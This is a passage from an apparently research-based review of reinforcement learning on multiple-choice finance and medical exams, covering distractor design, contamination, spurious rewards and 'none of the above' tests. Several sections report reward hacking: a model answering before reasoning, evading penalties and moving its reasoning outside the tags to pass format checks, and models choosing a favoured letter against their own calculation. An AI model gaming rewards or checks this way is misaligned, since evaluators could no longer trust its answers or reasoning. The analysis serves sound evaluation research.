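The comparison favours training with options, because four of the five benchmarks are multiple-choice and matching the test format raised scores in the earlier experiments. The fifth, PubMedQA, has short answers, but they are limited to yes, no or maybe, so it is a weak test of open-ended skill. On PubMedQA, training with the curated options scored highest for Qwen and lowest for Llama, below even the untrained model, although the differences for Llama are tiny. None of the benchmarks required the models to write out a diagnosis or a treatment,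 so the experiment provides little evidence about whether curated options or conversion teaches more usable medical knowledge.

The size of the gain is also less certain than the paper suggests. Its headline improvements of 3.2 points for both models (3.3 for Llama after rounding up) are relative to the untrained models, not to models trained on the original options. The paper describes a check with three separate training runs as comparing curated with original options, but the check's averages for the original options, 39.33% and 48.59%, almost exactly match the untrained models' scores in the main table. One of the two tables is probably mislabelled. If it is the three-run table, the only evidence for an advantage over the original medical options is a single run per model.

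In a separate experiment on law questions, Qwen2.5-14B scored 61.7% untrained, 68.3% after training with the original options and 71.1% after training with curated ones, averaged over three runs. But the test set had only about 100 questions, so the gain from curating the options is roughly three more correct answers.

Results elsewhere don't settle the choice of format. In one case that favours multiple choice, *Asking like Socrates* (2025), a paper on satellite images, reports higher scores and a smoother rise in reward after its questions became multiple-choice. Lucky guesses would also make the reward smoother, so only the higher scores are evidence of better learning.

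According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), the medical model KMed-31B was trained on converted questions from one exam collection and multiple-choice questions from another. Its developers excluded multiple-choice questions that the starting model got right in all or none of ten attempts. This removes easy questions but would keep most of those beyond the model's ability, because the model would probably guess right at least once in ten attempts.

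### Answering first and reasoning afterwards

If a model can often find the right letter quickly, training does little to encourage long reasoning. *Med-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft Research, reports this effect. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with no previous training in following instructions, on 10,178 MedQA questions with more than four options each. The model was supposed to reason inside one pair of tags and then answer inside another. A correct letter scored 1, a wrong one 0, and a badly formatted response −1.

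At first the model ignored the format, then followed it with long explanations, then reasoned more concisely. Later it took a shortcut, opening its reasoning with a statement such as "The correct answer is C" and justifying the choice afterwards, in far fewer words. A language model writes from left to right, so reasoning after the letter cannot help to choose it.

Zhang and colleagues tried to penalise early answers, but the model used other wordings that revealed the answer. Penalising wrong answers made the shortcut more common and slightly lowered the scores. The model later moved its reasoning in front of the opening tag and put only the answer inside, which satisfied the format check. By the end of training it mostly reasoned in the right place again, though some responses still used the shortcut.

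They suspected that the list of options caused this behaviour, because they knew of no similar reports from mathematics or programming, but they did not test this by training a copy without options. They also thought a larger model, or one given supervised training first, might be less prone to it. DianJin-R1 and Fin-R1 both had supervised training first, so the result may not apply to them.

Despite the shortcut, the model seems to have learned something in training that carried over to other questions. It scored about the same on MedQA as a copy with supervised training on the answers, and about eight points higher on 818 health questions from MMLU-Pro. But the supervised copy had learned to answer without reasoning, so the comparison may mainly show that reasoning helps.

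Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, added penalties for answering without reasoning first and for putting reasoning in the wrong place. They report fewer cases of both, along with good accuracy. Such penalties can make a model write its reasoning first, but they cannot make the answer depend on that reasoning.

### Right number, wrong letter

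The experiment closest to numerical finance questions uses school mathematics. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned word problems into four-option questions whose distractors reflect common procedural mistakes. They trained models with GRPO on two versions of 1,266 questions, one with the options shuffled and the other with the correct answer always at A. They rewarded only correct answers in both versions.

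On a test of 135 shuffled questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 82% after training on shuffled questions. After training with the correct answer always at A, it scored 31% and chose A 94% of the time. Some models could still solve the problems but chose the wrong letter. One correctly calculated a 2-dollar difference between the prices of two juice boxes, which was option D, but answered A. After training with the answer always at A, Qwen2.5-3B reached the right number but chose the wrong letter in 19% of responses when measured by a script that read the last number in the reasoning, and in 66% when measured by a language-model judge. Despite this gap, both methods gave much lower figures after shuffled training, 0% and 6%.

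Larger Qwen models mostly did not develop the habit. The training may also have encouraged the habit, since its first stage asked for a letter with no reasoning. Real question banks don't always put the correct answer at A, and Mishra and colleagues did not test milder patterns. Their results with shuffled options are reassuring for finance because they suggest that a model rewarded only for the letter will normally choose the option its calculation supports.

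Requiring the value instead of the letter would remove this risk. *Cog-DRIFT* (Chen, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) required the value for mathematics problems that a small Qwen model had failed in all 64 attempts. Adding four options raised accuracy from zero to 33.8%, clearly above the 25% expected by chance. The correction for guessing would put the model's knowledge at 12%, although it had solved none of these problems without options. Options evidently help a model in ways the correction does not account for, for example by letting it test each value in turn.

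They then gave models supervised training on the successful solutions and tested them on the original problems without options. Accuracy was 11.1% after training with four options, 15.5% with ten, and 18.9% with a format that showed only part of the answer, such as one digit, and had the model fill in the rest. Accuracy was therefore higher when the training format revealed less about the answer. Some of this accuracy may come from memory, because the test repeated the training problems.

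Selecting hard questions, as the DianJin team apparently did, may also select incomplete or unanswerable ones. In the same paper, GPT-5.4 classified only 5,922 of the 8,922 problems that the Qwen model always failed as complete and answerable.

### Three-option finance questions

In the three-year bond question, a model that counts one payment too few or too many gets 98.17 or 96.53 instead of the correct 97.33. With the original distractors of 100.00 and 102.78, the closest option is still 97.33, so either mistake earns the reward. Using 98.17 and 96.53 as the distractors prevents both mistakes from being rewarded.

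The two wrong options in a CFA question can match only two specific mistakes, and any other error may still lead to the correct option. A small arithmetic slip that gives 97.10 earns the reward with either set of distractors, but could be marked wrong if the question had no options. A distractor based on a specific error does clearly penalise that error, but only if the model makes it. Examiners write distractors for human candidates, whose mistakes may differ from a model's.

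Iterative Distractor Curation could find the model's own mistakes, but it would need changes for calculations. It measures how tempting each distractor is by asking the model for a letter without any working. On the bond question, this would show which price looks plausible at a glance, not which error the model makes when it discounts the payments. The method might also favour a distractor such as 97.30, which might pass the equivalence check because its value differs from the correct answer, but would mainly penalise the model for rounding. It would be safer to let the model solve the question without options, collect its most common wrong results, and use those far enough from the correct price as distractors.

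The order of the options can also give away the answer. If the options are in numerical order, and one error gives a result that is too low and the other a result that is too high, the correct answer is always B. A question bank built mostly from such pairs of errors would therefore reward a preference for B. Shuffling the options during training would remove the pattern but depart slightly from the exam's format.

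Concept questions are more like the medical questions. In CFLUE's copyright question, curated distractors could describe other kinds of evidence so that "preliminary evidence" no longer stands out. The multiple-answer questions in the Chinese exams would need a different method, because Iterative Distractor Curation assumes a single correct option.

The number of options matters when developers compare exams. Most single-answer CFLUE questions seem to have four options, while CFA questions have three. A model trained on one exam and tested on the other may lose marks because the format changed, and a model trained and tested on the same format may gain marks without knowing more finance. In the MMLU-Pro experiments, training with two options instead of four changed Llama's score on two-option questions by only 0.3 points but Qwen's by 5.5, so the size of the effect on a finance model is hard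 to predict without testing.

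## Question banks the model may already have seen

A high score on a finance exam is better evidence of knowledge when the questions are new to the model. The text used in the model's initial training may contain the test questions. A question bank may also have near copies of the same question in its training and test parts. Reinforcement learning goes through the same questions several times, which lets a model memorise their answers.

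Memorising training questions helps on a held-out test only if the test contains near copies of them. Test questions that appeared in the model's original training text raise its score even before reinforcement learning, and they can also increase the gain if reinforcement learning makes the model better at recalling what it has stored. Suppose a model has already seen a fifth of the test questions, and better recall raises its accuracy on those from 75% to 100%. Its total score rises by five points without it learning any finance. DianJin-R1's 7B model gained about as much on CFLUE.

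### The Chinese question banks

Zhu and colleagues built CFLUE from mock exams that were publicly available online. They started with 166,681 questions and kept 38,636 after removing duplicates and questions that relied on images or tables. To reduce contamination, they took questions only from PDF and Word documents, not from the text of web pages. But a developer of language models could extract the same text with standard software, as they did, and other websites may carry the questions as ordinary text. GPT-4 reworded the questions, but a model might still recognise them.

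CFLUE is on GitHub with its answers and explanations, so newer models may have been trained on the reworded questions too. It appeared in 2024, the same year as Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models.

CFLUE's first results are compatible with some contamination but do not prove it. Qwen-72B, an earlier Alibaba model, answered 72.8% of the exam questions correctly, and GPT-4 answered 60.9%. GPT-4 averaged slightly higher on CFLUE's other tasks, such as translation and summarising, scoring 49.6 to Qwen-72B's 48.3. Qwen-72B's training data may have included some of the mock exams, or it may have contained more Chinese text about financial rules.

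Near copies are a separate problem, because mock papers for the same exam can easily contain one question in two wordings or with a different company name. Zhu and colleagues removed duplicates but report no check for near copies across the training and test parts. They assigned a random 80% of the bank to training, so if a test question has one near copy, there is an 80% chance that the copy is in the training part. With two near copies, the chance that at least one is there rises to 96%.

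CFLUE's paper contains some indirect evidence against a large effect. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen-7B, a small model, on the training part and broke down its test accuracy by type of question:

| Type of question | Qwen-7B before training | After training on CFLUE |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 54.0% | 52.0% |
| Several correct answers | 27.1% | 50.3% |
| True-false | 52.4% | 55.0% |

Remembering near copies should help with every type of question, but almost all of the improvement was on questions with several correct answers, so the model may mainly have learned when to give more than one letter. The training changed only a small set of added parameters, and a model with heavier training might remember more.

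For DianJin-R1, the overlap would matter more in the supervised stage, which used 26,672 multiple-choice questions (about 69% of the bank), than in reinforcement learning, which used 4,096 (about 11%). If every test question had exactly one near copy elsewhere in the bank, only about 410 of the 3,864 test questions would have that copy among the 4,096. The model gained 187 correct answers during reinforcement learning, so memorising near copies directly could explain the whole gain only if they were extremely common. This calculation leaves out the possibility that reinforcement learning also made the model better at recalling answers from the supervised stage.

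### FinCorpus and FinanceIQ

Du Xiaoman published both FinCorpus, which includes a file of exam questions for training, and FinanceIQ, which developers often use as a test. Because they share a publisher, the two may contain some of the same questions, so it is worth comparing them before training on one and testing on the other. A search for identical text would miss reworded questions, so a thorough check would also compare meanings and answers.

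The overlap is more direct for Fin-R1, whose training data included examples from both collections. Its score on FinanceIQ would mean little unless its developers excluded the training questions from the test.

FEVO's training data included about 23,000 converted questions from Du Xiaoman. The version trained by reinforcement learning alone gained only 0.5 points on FinanceIQ, which suggests little useful overlap between the training questions and the benchmark. But the version with a supervised stage gained 8.4 points from reinforcement learning, its largest gain on any of the three main multiple-choice benchmarks. Both overlap and better reasoning could have contributed to that gain.

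### CFA mock exams

Patel and colleagues had no past exam papers available, so they took 540 Level I and 176 Level II questions from CFA Institute's official Practice Packs for 2024 and 2025. They took 264 Level III questions from the 2025 mock exams of AnalystPrep, a commercial publisher.

The researchers chose recent, paid material partly to reduce the risk of contamination, but they acknowledge that paraphrases or discussions of the questions could still have reached the models' training data. The 2024 questions were new to the June 2023 version of GPT-4 that they tested, unless the institute had reused older ones. However, the questions are older than Gemini 3.0 Pro, which dates from November 2025.

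Research can also make paywalled questions public. Patel and colleagues print several complete questions with their answers to illustrate GPT-5's mistakes. FinRL Contest's *Task 2 FinGPT Agents in Real Life*, a competition for finance models, offers participants a set of 716 CFA questions. The number of questions in each of the ten topics exactly matches Patel and colleagues' Level I and II sets, so they are probably the same questions. The contest encourages participants to use reinforcement learning but forbids them to train on this set. Someone who finds the questions later may not know about that rule.

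*Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger set of 1,560 multiple-choice questions from the institute's own mock exams. The Level I exams are from 2024, the Level II exams from 2025 and the Level III exams from 2022 to 2024. Some of the Level I and II questions may also be in Patel and colleagues' set, since the publisher and years are the same.

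OpenAI's o1 model scored 94.8% on Level I, 89.3% on Level II and 79.1% on Level III. The Level II result is especially useful because o1 came out in 2024, so its training data probably predates most of the 2025 exam papers. A model can therefore score close to 90% on questions it is unlikely to have seen, although the institute may have reused some older ones.

When Yao and colleagues also gave the models relevant passages from the CFA curriculum, o1's Level III score rose from 79.1% to 87.7%, but its Level I score did not change. The Level III improvement suggests that o1 had been missing knowledge and had not simply memorised those answers. The Level I result is harder to interpret, because the passages would not help a model that already knew the material or had memorised the questions.

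### Near-perfect scores and the reward

The table shows the results of Patel and colleagues when they asked the models to reason step by step.

| Model | Level I | Level II | Level III, multiple-choice | Level III, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.9% | 69.9% | 65.9% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4o | 90.6% | 73.9% | 68.9% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91.3% | 85.8% | 81.8% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 94.8% | 89.8% | 74.2% | 79.0% |
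| Grok 4 | 95.9% | 86.4% | 78.0% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1% | 92.6% | 86.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5 | 96.7% | 92.6% | 75.0% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 97.0% | 92.0% | 80.3% | 92.0% |

The best scores on the first two levels were 97.6% for Gemini 3.0 Pro on Level I and 94.3% for GPT-5 on Level II, both from asking for the answer directly. The Level III multiple-choice scores come from only 132 questions, so differences of a few points between models mean little. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may score higher.

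Questions this easy seldom produce groups of rollouts with both right and wrong answers, which GRPO needs in order to learn. If a model had a 97.6% chance of getting each question right, about 18% of groups of eight rollouts would be mixed. At 59%, the Level I score of an older ChatGPT model, 98% would be. The true share for a strong model is probably below 18%, because its errors tend to fall on the same few questions, and it would learn nothing if it always failed those and always passed the rest.

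The remaining errors are also unevenly spread across topics. Five of the six newest models in the table made no mistakes on the 43 Level I questions about quantitative methods. Ethics accounts for 24 of the 176 Level II questions but 11 of DeepSeek-V3.1's 25 errors at that level. Reinforcement learning on these questions would therefore teach such a model more about professional ethics than about any other topic.

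Some of the remaining errors may lie in the answer key. One Level I question asks which statement is most accurate under Modigliani and Miller's first proposition without taxes, which says that a company's value doesn't depend on its mix of debt and equity. GPT-5 chose the statement that a rising cost of equity exactly offsets the greater use of cheaper debt. The key gives the statement that shareholders demand a higher return as debt increases. Finance textbooks usually present that as the second proposition, so GPT-5's answer is at least defensible. Training on this question would push the model away from GPT-5's answer.

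Near-perfect scores are less of a problem for the smaller models that finance teams train. DianJin-R1's 7B model scored about 75% on CFLUE before reinforcement learning. At that accuracy, many of its groups of answers would still have contained both right and wrong ones.

### Gains from random rewards

Experiments in mathematics show that scores can rise even when the reward contains no information about the right answer. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with several different rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics. Here "spurious" describes rewards unrelated to correctness, not correct answers reached by flawed reasoning. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

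| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Chance alone, with even odds | +21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the required box | +13.8 |

The gain from random rewards is more than four times DianJin-R1's gain on CFLUE. A higher score after reinforcement learning therefore doesn't by itself show that the model learned anything from the answer key.

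The effect depends strongly on the model and the test. According to Gupta and Joshi, who survey the debate, Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse with the same random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to GRPO's cap on how much one step can change a response's probability. The cap favours habits that were common before training, such as Qwen2.5-Math's habit of reasoning in computer code.

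### Memorised mathematics problems

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation, that Qwen2.5 had already seen the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often the models reproduced the rest word for word.

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
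| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The contrast between old and new tests is strong evidence of memorisation. When given only the first 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the problems in the older MATH-500 but only 2% of those in the newer LiveMathBench.

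Wu and colleagues also use GRPO's cap to explain how random rewards could draw out stored answers. Suppose one training step may change a token's probability by at most 20%. A token with a probability of 0.5 can then rise to 0.6 or fall to 0.4, and random updates in the two directions roughly cancel out. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02. Since no probability can exceed 1, that limit never restrains the token, and random updates tend to push it further up. Memorised text consists largely of such high-probability tokens.

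Qwen2.5-Math-7B had not learned to use its standard chat format, and it did much worse when the researchers put the problems into that format. Much of its improvement during training only brought it back to the score it could already reach without the format.

As a test with no possible memorisation, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic problems. They trained on 700 and tested on 300, once with five calculation steps per problem and once with ten. Exact answers often had many decimal places, so they gave partial credit for a close one. For a model answer *a* and a correct answer *b*, the reward was

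$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},1\right)$$

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards brought no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

This experiment supports the memorisation explanation but does not prove it. Besides being new, the long arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in leaving little room for choosing a method, and the partial credit made the correct reward more informative. Newly written problems of the same kind as those in MATH-500 would have made a closer comparison.

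### Replies to the contamination explanation

Chen and colleagues accept that Qwen2.5-Math may have seen MATH-500, but they argue that their own training problems were clean because the model's published list of training sources doesn't include them. Some of those problems come from the AMC and AIME competitions. Qwen2.5 could complete other problems from both competitions, so a problem's absence from the list is weak evidence that it is new to the model. But Chen and colleagues also report gains from random rewards in other model families, which are harder to explain by contamination in Qwen alone.

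*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorisation explanation, proposing that random or incorrect rewards make Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers instead of using general reasoning.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that memory is not the whole explanation. In this experiment, a version of OLMo-2 received random rewards for responses to prompts made of random tokens, which contained no real problems that could have triggered stored answers. When the prompts kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the model's accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The result was sharply different without the instruction. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

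Other replies question the starting scores. Shao and colleagues' follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that changing the prompt, without any training, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that to support a claim of improved reasoning, a trained model should at least beat the untrained model's score with standard, simple prompts, such as a few worked examples or a request to reason step by step.

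Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unresolved. They recommend that researchers test more than one family of models, include runs with random and format-only rewards, check for contamination, and use benchmarks newer than the model.

### Finance models built on Qwen2.5

DianJin-R1, Fin-R1 and FEVO all start from Qwen2.5, so the debate matters for finance. But these experiments used mathematics problems, so they do not show that Qwen2.5 has memorised CFLUE or FinanceIQ. The finance models also use the general version of Qwen2.5, which completed far fewer MATH-500 problems than the mathematics version.

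Wu and colleagues also found that random rewards produced only marginal gains in Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions and use the chat format. DianJin-R1's 7B model and FEVO's 32B model started from instruction-trained versions too, so random rewards might do little for them. This would still need testing on finance questions, because a model that already knows the format can still learn to recall answers more reliably.

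Multiple-choice questions also make memorisation harder to spot, because a model shown only part of a question could easily guess the correct letter from three options. A correct number for an incomplete open-ended problem would suggest that the model had memorised the answer.

### Tests for memorised questions

To test for memorisation, a researcher could give the model a truncated question, such as "A three-year bond with a 5% annual coupon, face value 100 and", and see whether it supplies the 6% yield and all three options. One success would mean little, because 6% is a common choice and the options follow from standard calculations. Repeated success with unusual names or figures would be much stronger evidence. Llama reproduced the last fifth of 17.8% of MATH-500 problems, which shows how predictable some endings are. The test therefore needs a comparison with other models or with new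 questions. For CFLUE, researchers would have to try both the original wording and GPT-4's version. A failure doesn't rule out memorisation, since a model may remember an answer without the exact question.

If a model scores much higher when the options are in their published order than when they are shuffled, it may have memorised the answer letters. It may instead just favour certain positions, which researchers can check by shuffling the options in new questions. Shuffling won't detect whether a model has memorised the content of the correct option.

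**Changing the numbers.** If the yield in the bond question rises from 6% to 7%, the correct price falls from 97.33 to 94.75. A model that remembers the original answer may choose 97.33 if it is kept as one of the wrong options. The new calculation should be about as hard as the old one, because otherwise a lower score might reflect the change in difficulty. This method covers only the part of an exam that requires calculation. Zhu and colleagues identified 334 quantitative questions in CFLUE's test set, about 9%, while 22% of Patel and colleagues' Level I questions and 41% of their Level II questions require a calculation. In a conceptual question, the researcher would have to change a fact so that another option becomes correct.

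Questions written after a model's training data ends are the best protection against memorised answers, provided the publisher hasn't recycled old ones. Comparing scores on old and new papers is harder, because the exam may have changed. Calculation questions made up 42% of the Level I questions in an earlier study but only 22% in Patel and colleagues' set, partly because CFA Institute had revised the curriculum. A lower score on the new papers could therefore reflect different content rather than the loss of memorised answers.

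To judge a gain from reinforcement learning, researchers need to apply these tests before and after training. They could, for example, divide CFLUE's test questions into those the starting model can complete from a fragment and those it cannot. If DianJin-R1 gained mostly on the first group, better recall would be a likely cause. If it gained just as much on the second, memorisation of the original text would be a much weaker explanation, though near copies in the training data could still have helped.

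## Altered exam questions that expose guessing

Financial knowledge and good test-taking usually lead to the same option, so an ordinary exam score doesn't show which one a model used. Researchers can alter a question so that the two lead to different options. For example, if "none of the above" replaces the correct option, a model that solves the problem will find its answer missing, while a model that picks the most plausible option will get the question wrong. Other tests remove a fact needed for the solution, hide the question, or hide the options.

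### Questions with a missing premise

*RealFin* (February 2026) is the main study of this kind in finance. Its 2,020 questions come from practice material for the English-language CFA exams and the Chinese accountancy (CPA) exam. Of these, 1,178 are complete and 842 are meant to lack a fact needed to justify a single answer.

Two annotators with a background in finance wrote the incomplete questions by hand. They removed an economic assumption, a method such as the depreciation rule, a contractual limit such as a loan covenant, or the accounting standard that applies. They then checked each other's work to make sure each question still made sense but no longer had a unique answer.

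The paper's main example is about a five-year euro government bond and has three versions:

- **Original.** The bond's yield should fall by 25 basis points (0.25 percentage points) in six months. The question asks which of three statements about the rolldown return, the return a bond earns as it moves closer to maturity, is correct.
- **Revised.** The question no longer gives the size of the fall. It asks for that size instead, and offers 10, 20, 25 and 30 basis points. The answer key says 25, although the remaining facts do not establish it.
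- **None of the above.** "None of the above" replaces 25 and becomes the correct answer.

GPT-5.1-mini, an OpenAI model, chose 25 in the revised version and rated its confidence 85 out of 100. In the last version, it wrote that it could not answer the question, then chose 20.

### Right option, missing reason

The most useful comparison is between how often a model chose "none of the above" and how often its explanation named the missing premise. The table gives both figures for 367 English and 175 Chinese questions, along with each model's average stated confidence on a scale of 0 to 100. XuanYuan3 and CFGPT2 are also finance models, and the two GPT-OSS models are general-purpose models from OpenAI.

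| Model | Chose it, English | Chose it, Chinese | Named premise, English | Named premise, Chinese | Confidence, English | Confidence, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DianJin-R1-32B | 88.3% | 77.7% | 29.2% | 5.7% | 93.7 | 77.8 |
| Fin-R1-7B | 84.5% | 77.7% | 42.5% | 41.1% | 93.8 | 90.3 |
| XuanYuan3-70B | 84.7% | 61.7% | 8.4% | 5.1% | 92.9 | 87.9 |
| CFGPT2-7B | 75.2% | 54.9% | 8.5% | 11.4% | 82.6 | 81.0 |
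| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.6% | 67.4% | 12.3% | 4.0% | 90.7 | 79.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.1% | 84.6% | 20.7% | 1.1% | 95.7 | 91.5 |

DianJin-R1-32B chose the correct option on 136 of the 175 Chinese questions but named the missing premise on only 10. On the English questions, it chose the correct option on 324 and named the premise on 107. A reward based only on the chosen option would have counted all 324 as correct. In both languages, Fin-R1 named the premise about half as often as it chose the correct option.

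Stated confidence does not help identify the unsupported answers. DianJin-R1's average confidence on the Chinese questions almost equals its share of correct letters but is far above its share of adequate explanations.

*RealFin* concludes that models often choose "none of the above" because it looks safe. That may be true, but the models were prompted to explain briefly why the chosen option was correct, not to identify the missing information, so a model could have detected that information was missing without mentioning it.

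DianJin-R1 and Fin-R1 were given the same prompt, so the prompt does not explain the difference between them. The paper attributes Fin-R1's better explanations to a design that checks the conditions of a question before answering, but Fin-R1's developers rewarded only the format and the final answer.

The general-purpose models accessed through commercial services chose "none of the above" less often. Five of them, including GPT-5.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose it on 57% to 72% of the English questions and 31% to 49% of the Chinese ones. By this measure, a finance model with 7 billion parameters is more cautious than much larger general models.

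### Weaknesses in RealFin

"None of the above" is the correct answer to every question in that test. A model that always chose it would score 100% without reading the questions, so the test cannot distinguish a model that rules out the other options from one that favours "none of the above" regardless of the question. A control would need questions in which "none of the above" appears but is wrong.

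Some of the supposedly incomplete questions also look complete. One printed sample asks at what level a partnership's income must be taxed to count as pass-through taxation. The keyed answer, only at the level of the individual partners, is correct and needs no further facts. A Chinese sample asks what information is needed to calculate the consumption tax on goods that one company processes for another, and the correct option lists that information. If "none of the above" replaces the correct option in such a question, a model can choose it from knowledge, but it has no missing premise to name in its explanation. The more such questions the set contains, the more the low explanation scores understate the models' reasoning.

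The scores on the revised questions are also hard to interpret. According to the paper's appendix, a response counts as correct if it matches the original question's reference answer, even though the facts no longer support that answer. In the bond example, however, the revised question asks for something else and has new options. The prompt requires a letter, so a model cannot decline to answer even if it detects that the facts don't support an answer.

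Thirteen of the 15 models scored higher on the revised English questions than on the originals, even though removing necessary facts should make the reference answer harder to find. Fin-R1 rose from 54.1% to 83.7% and DianJin-R1-32B from 73.0% to 88.3%. The paper suggests that the models filled the gaps with common assumptions that happened to match the answer key. A simpler explanation is that many revised questions are different and easier.

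*FinExam-10K* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark that shares several authors with *RealFin*, suggests the opposite. It collects 10,198 practice questions for the CFA and Financial Risk Manager (FRM) exams. Of these, 2,573 had lost a table, image or case description needed to answer them. The researchers classed a question as hard if its weighted average accuracy across 17 models was no more than a third. They found that 41% of the incomplete questions were hard, compared with 5% of the complete ones. Case-based questions may be harder anyway, but the gap is very large. Lin and colleagues also warn that a model that answers an incomplete question correctly has not necessarily reasoned from the facts given.

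On the original Chinese questions in *RealFin*, the seven models that the researchers ran on their own machines scored between 3% and 14%, while the seven they reached through commercial services scored between 69% and 81%. DianJin-R1-32B scored 13.8% and Fin-R1 7.6%, both below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions with one answer. Since DianJin-R1-32B scored 86.7% on CFLUE, these low scores are unlikely to measure knowledge of accounting.

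The researchers limited responses from the local models to 1,024 tokens, which could cut off a long chain of reasoning before the answer. But this probably explains only a small part of the problem. A breakdown in the appendix gives DianJin-R1-32B 16.9% instead of 13.8%. These figures fit 42 correct answers out of 249 and 304 questions, so the breakdown probably leaves out 55 unreadable responses. Even without those, the score is far too low. Multiple-answer questions are a more likely cause, since a script that handled combinations such as BCD badly would reject many correct answers. The paper does not report separate scores for these questions.

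DianJin-R1-32B and both GPT-OSS models have exactly the same scores in the revised and "none of the above" tests, to two decimal places and in both languages. The correct option differs between the tests, so six exact matches are very unlikely. One set of results may have been entered twice by mistake, in which case DianJin-R1's 88.3% might not be a "none of the above" score. Fin-R1's scores differ between the tests.

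*RealFin* tests only finished models, not versions saved before reinforcement learning, so its results cannot show whether rewards for exam answers caused the behaviour.

### When "none of the above" can be wrong

*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) used the missing control in tests of 27 models on 15 general benchmarks. Among four-option questions, "none of the above" replaced the correct option in a quarter and a wrong option in the rest, so a model that simply favoured it would make many mistakes. The study shuffled the options, so the actual wording was "No other option is correct".

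| Model | Chose it when it was correct | Chose it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 58% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 48% | 43% |
| QwQ-32B | 36% | 37% |

The two DeepSeek models, smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, used the option selectively. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, chose it about equally often whether it was right or wrong, so the choice carried no information. A test like *RealFin*'s would show only the first column, where QwQ-32B does not look much worse than the smaller DeepSeek model.

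Raman and colleagues also showed the models the options without any question. Reasoning models chose "none of the above" 56% of the time and other models 30%, though that option was correct only 25% of the time. In their reasoning, the reasoning models often treated the task as a trick question. Some of the high scores in *RealFin* could also come from models suspecting a trick.

*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite tendency in tests of 28 models on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Performance fell by 30% to 50% when "none of the above" was the correct answer. The drop was 14.6% in mathematics and 48.1% in business ethics, perhaps because a calculation gives a model a definite result to compare with the options.

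Even when a model does the calculation, it may discard the result if that number isn't listed. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) describes models that kept recalculating until they reached one of the listed numbers instead of choosing "none of the above" or "something else". This happened in about 29% of the multiple-choice responses from a Gemma model and 14% of those from a Llama model. On the three-year bond question, such a model might correctly calculate 97.33, find only 96.53 and 98.17 on the list, and change its working to reach one of them.

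*WiCkeD* (2025), which uses "none of the above" to make benchmarks harder, reports that the option can also reduce human examinees' confidence and lead them to avoid it even when it is correct.

### Options without the question

In a choices-only test, the model sees the options but not the question. If it still beats chance, the options must contain useful information, or the model has memorised them.

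Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave this test to 12 models, using 1,000 questions each from ARC (school science), MMLU, and Super GPQA (graduate-level subjects). All 12 models scored well above chance. GPT-5 chose the correct option for 55.7% of the ARC questions without seeing the questions themselves, when random guessing would get about 25%.

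Reasoning before answering helped the models less when they saw only the options. It significantly raised accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 25 of 36 when they also saw the question. Longer reasoning made little further difference.

The models still tried to answer when given "I don't know" as a fifth option. GPT-5 Mini's choices-only score on ARC fell from 52.9% to 48.5%, still almost twice the chance level.

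Balepur and colleagues read 180 of the models' explanations for ARC questions to find out how they chose answers without seeing the questions. Some relied on superficial cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time if it then chose the correct answer, and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one.

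A model that scores highly when shown only the answer choices may still know the subject. For example, if three of four statements about copyright are false, a candidate can use legal knowledge to find the true one. But a high score shows that the questions can be answered without being read, so they are a poor test of whether the model can apply a rule to a case.

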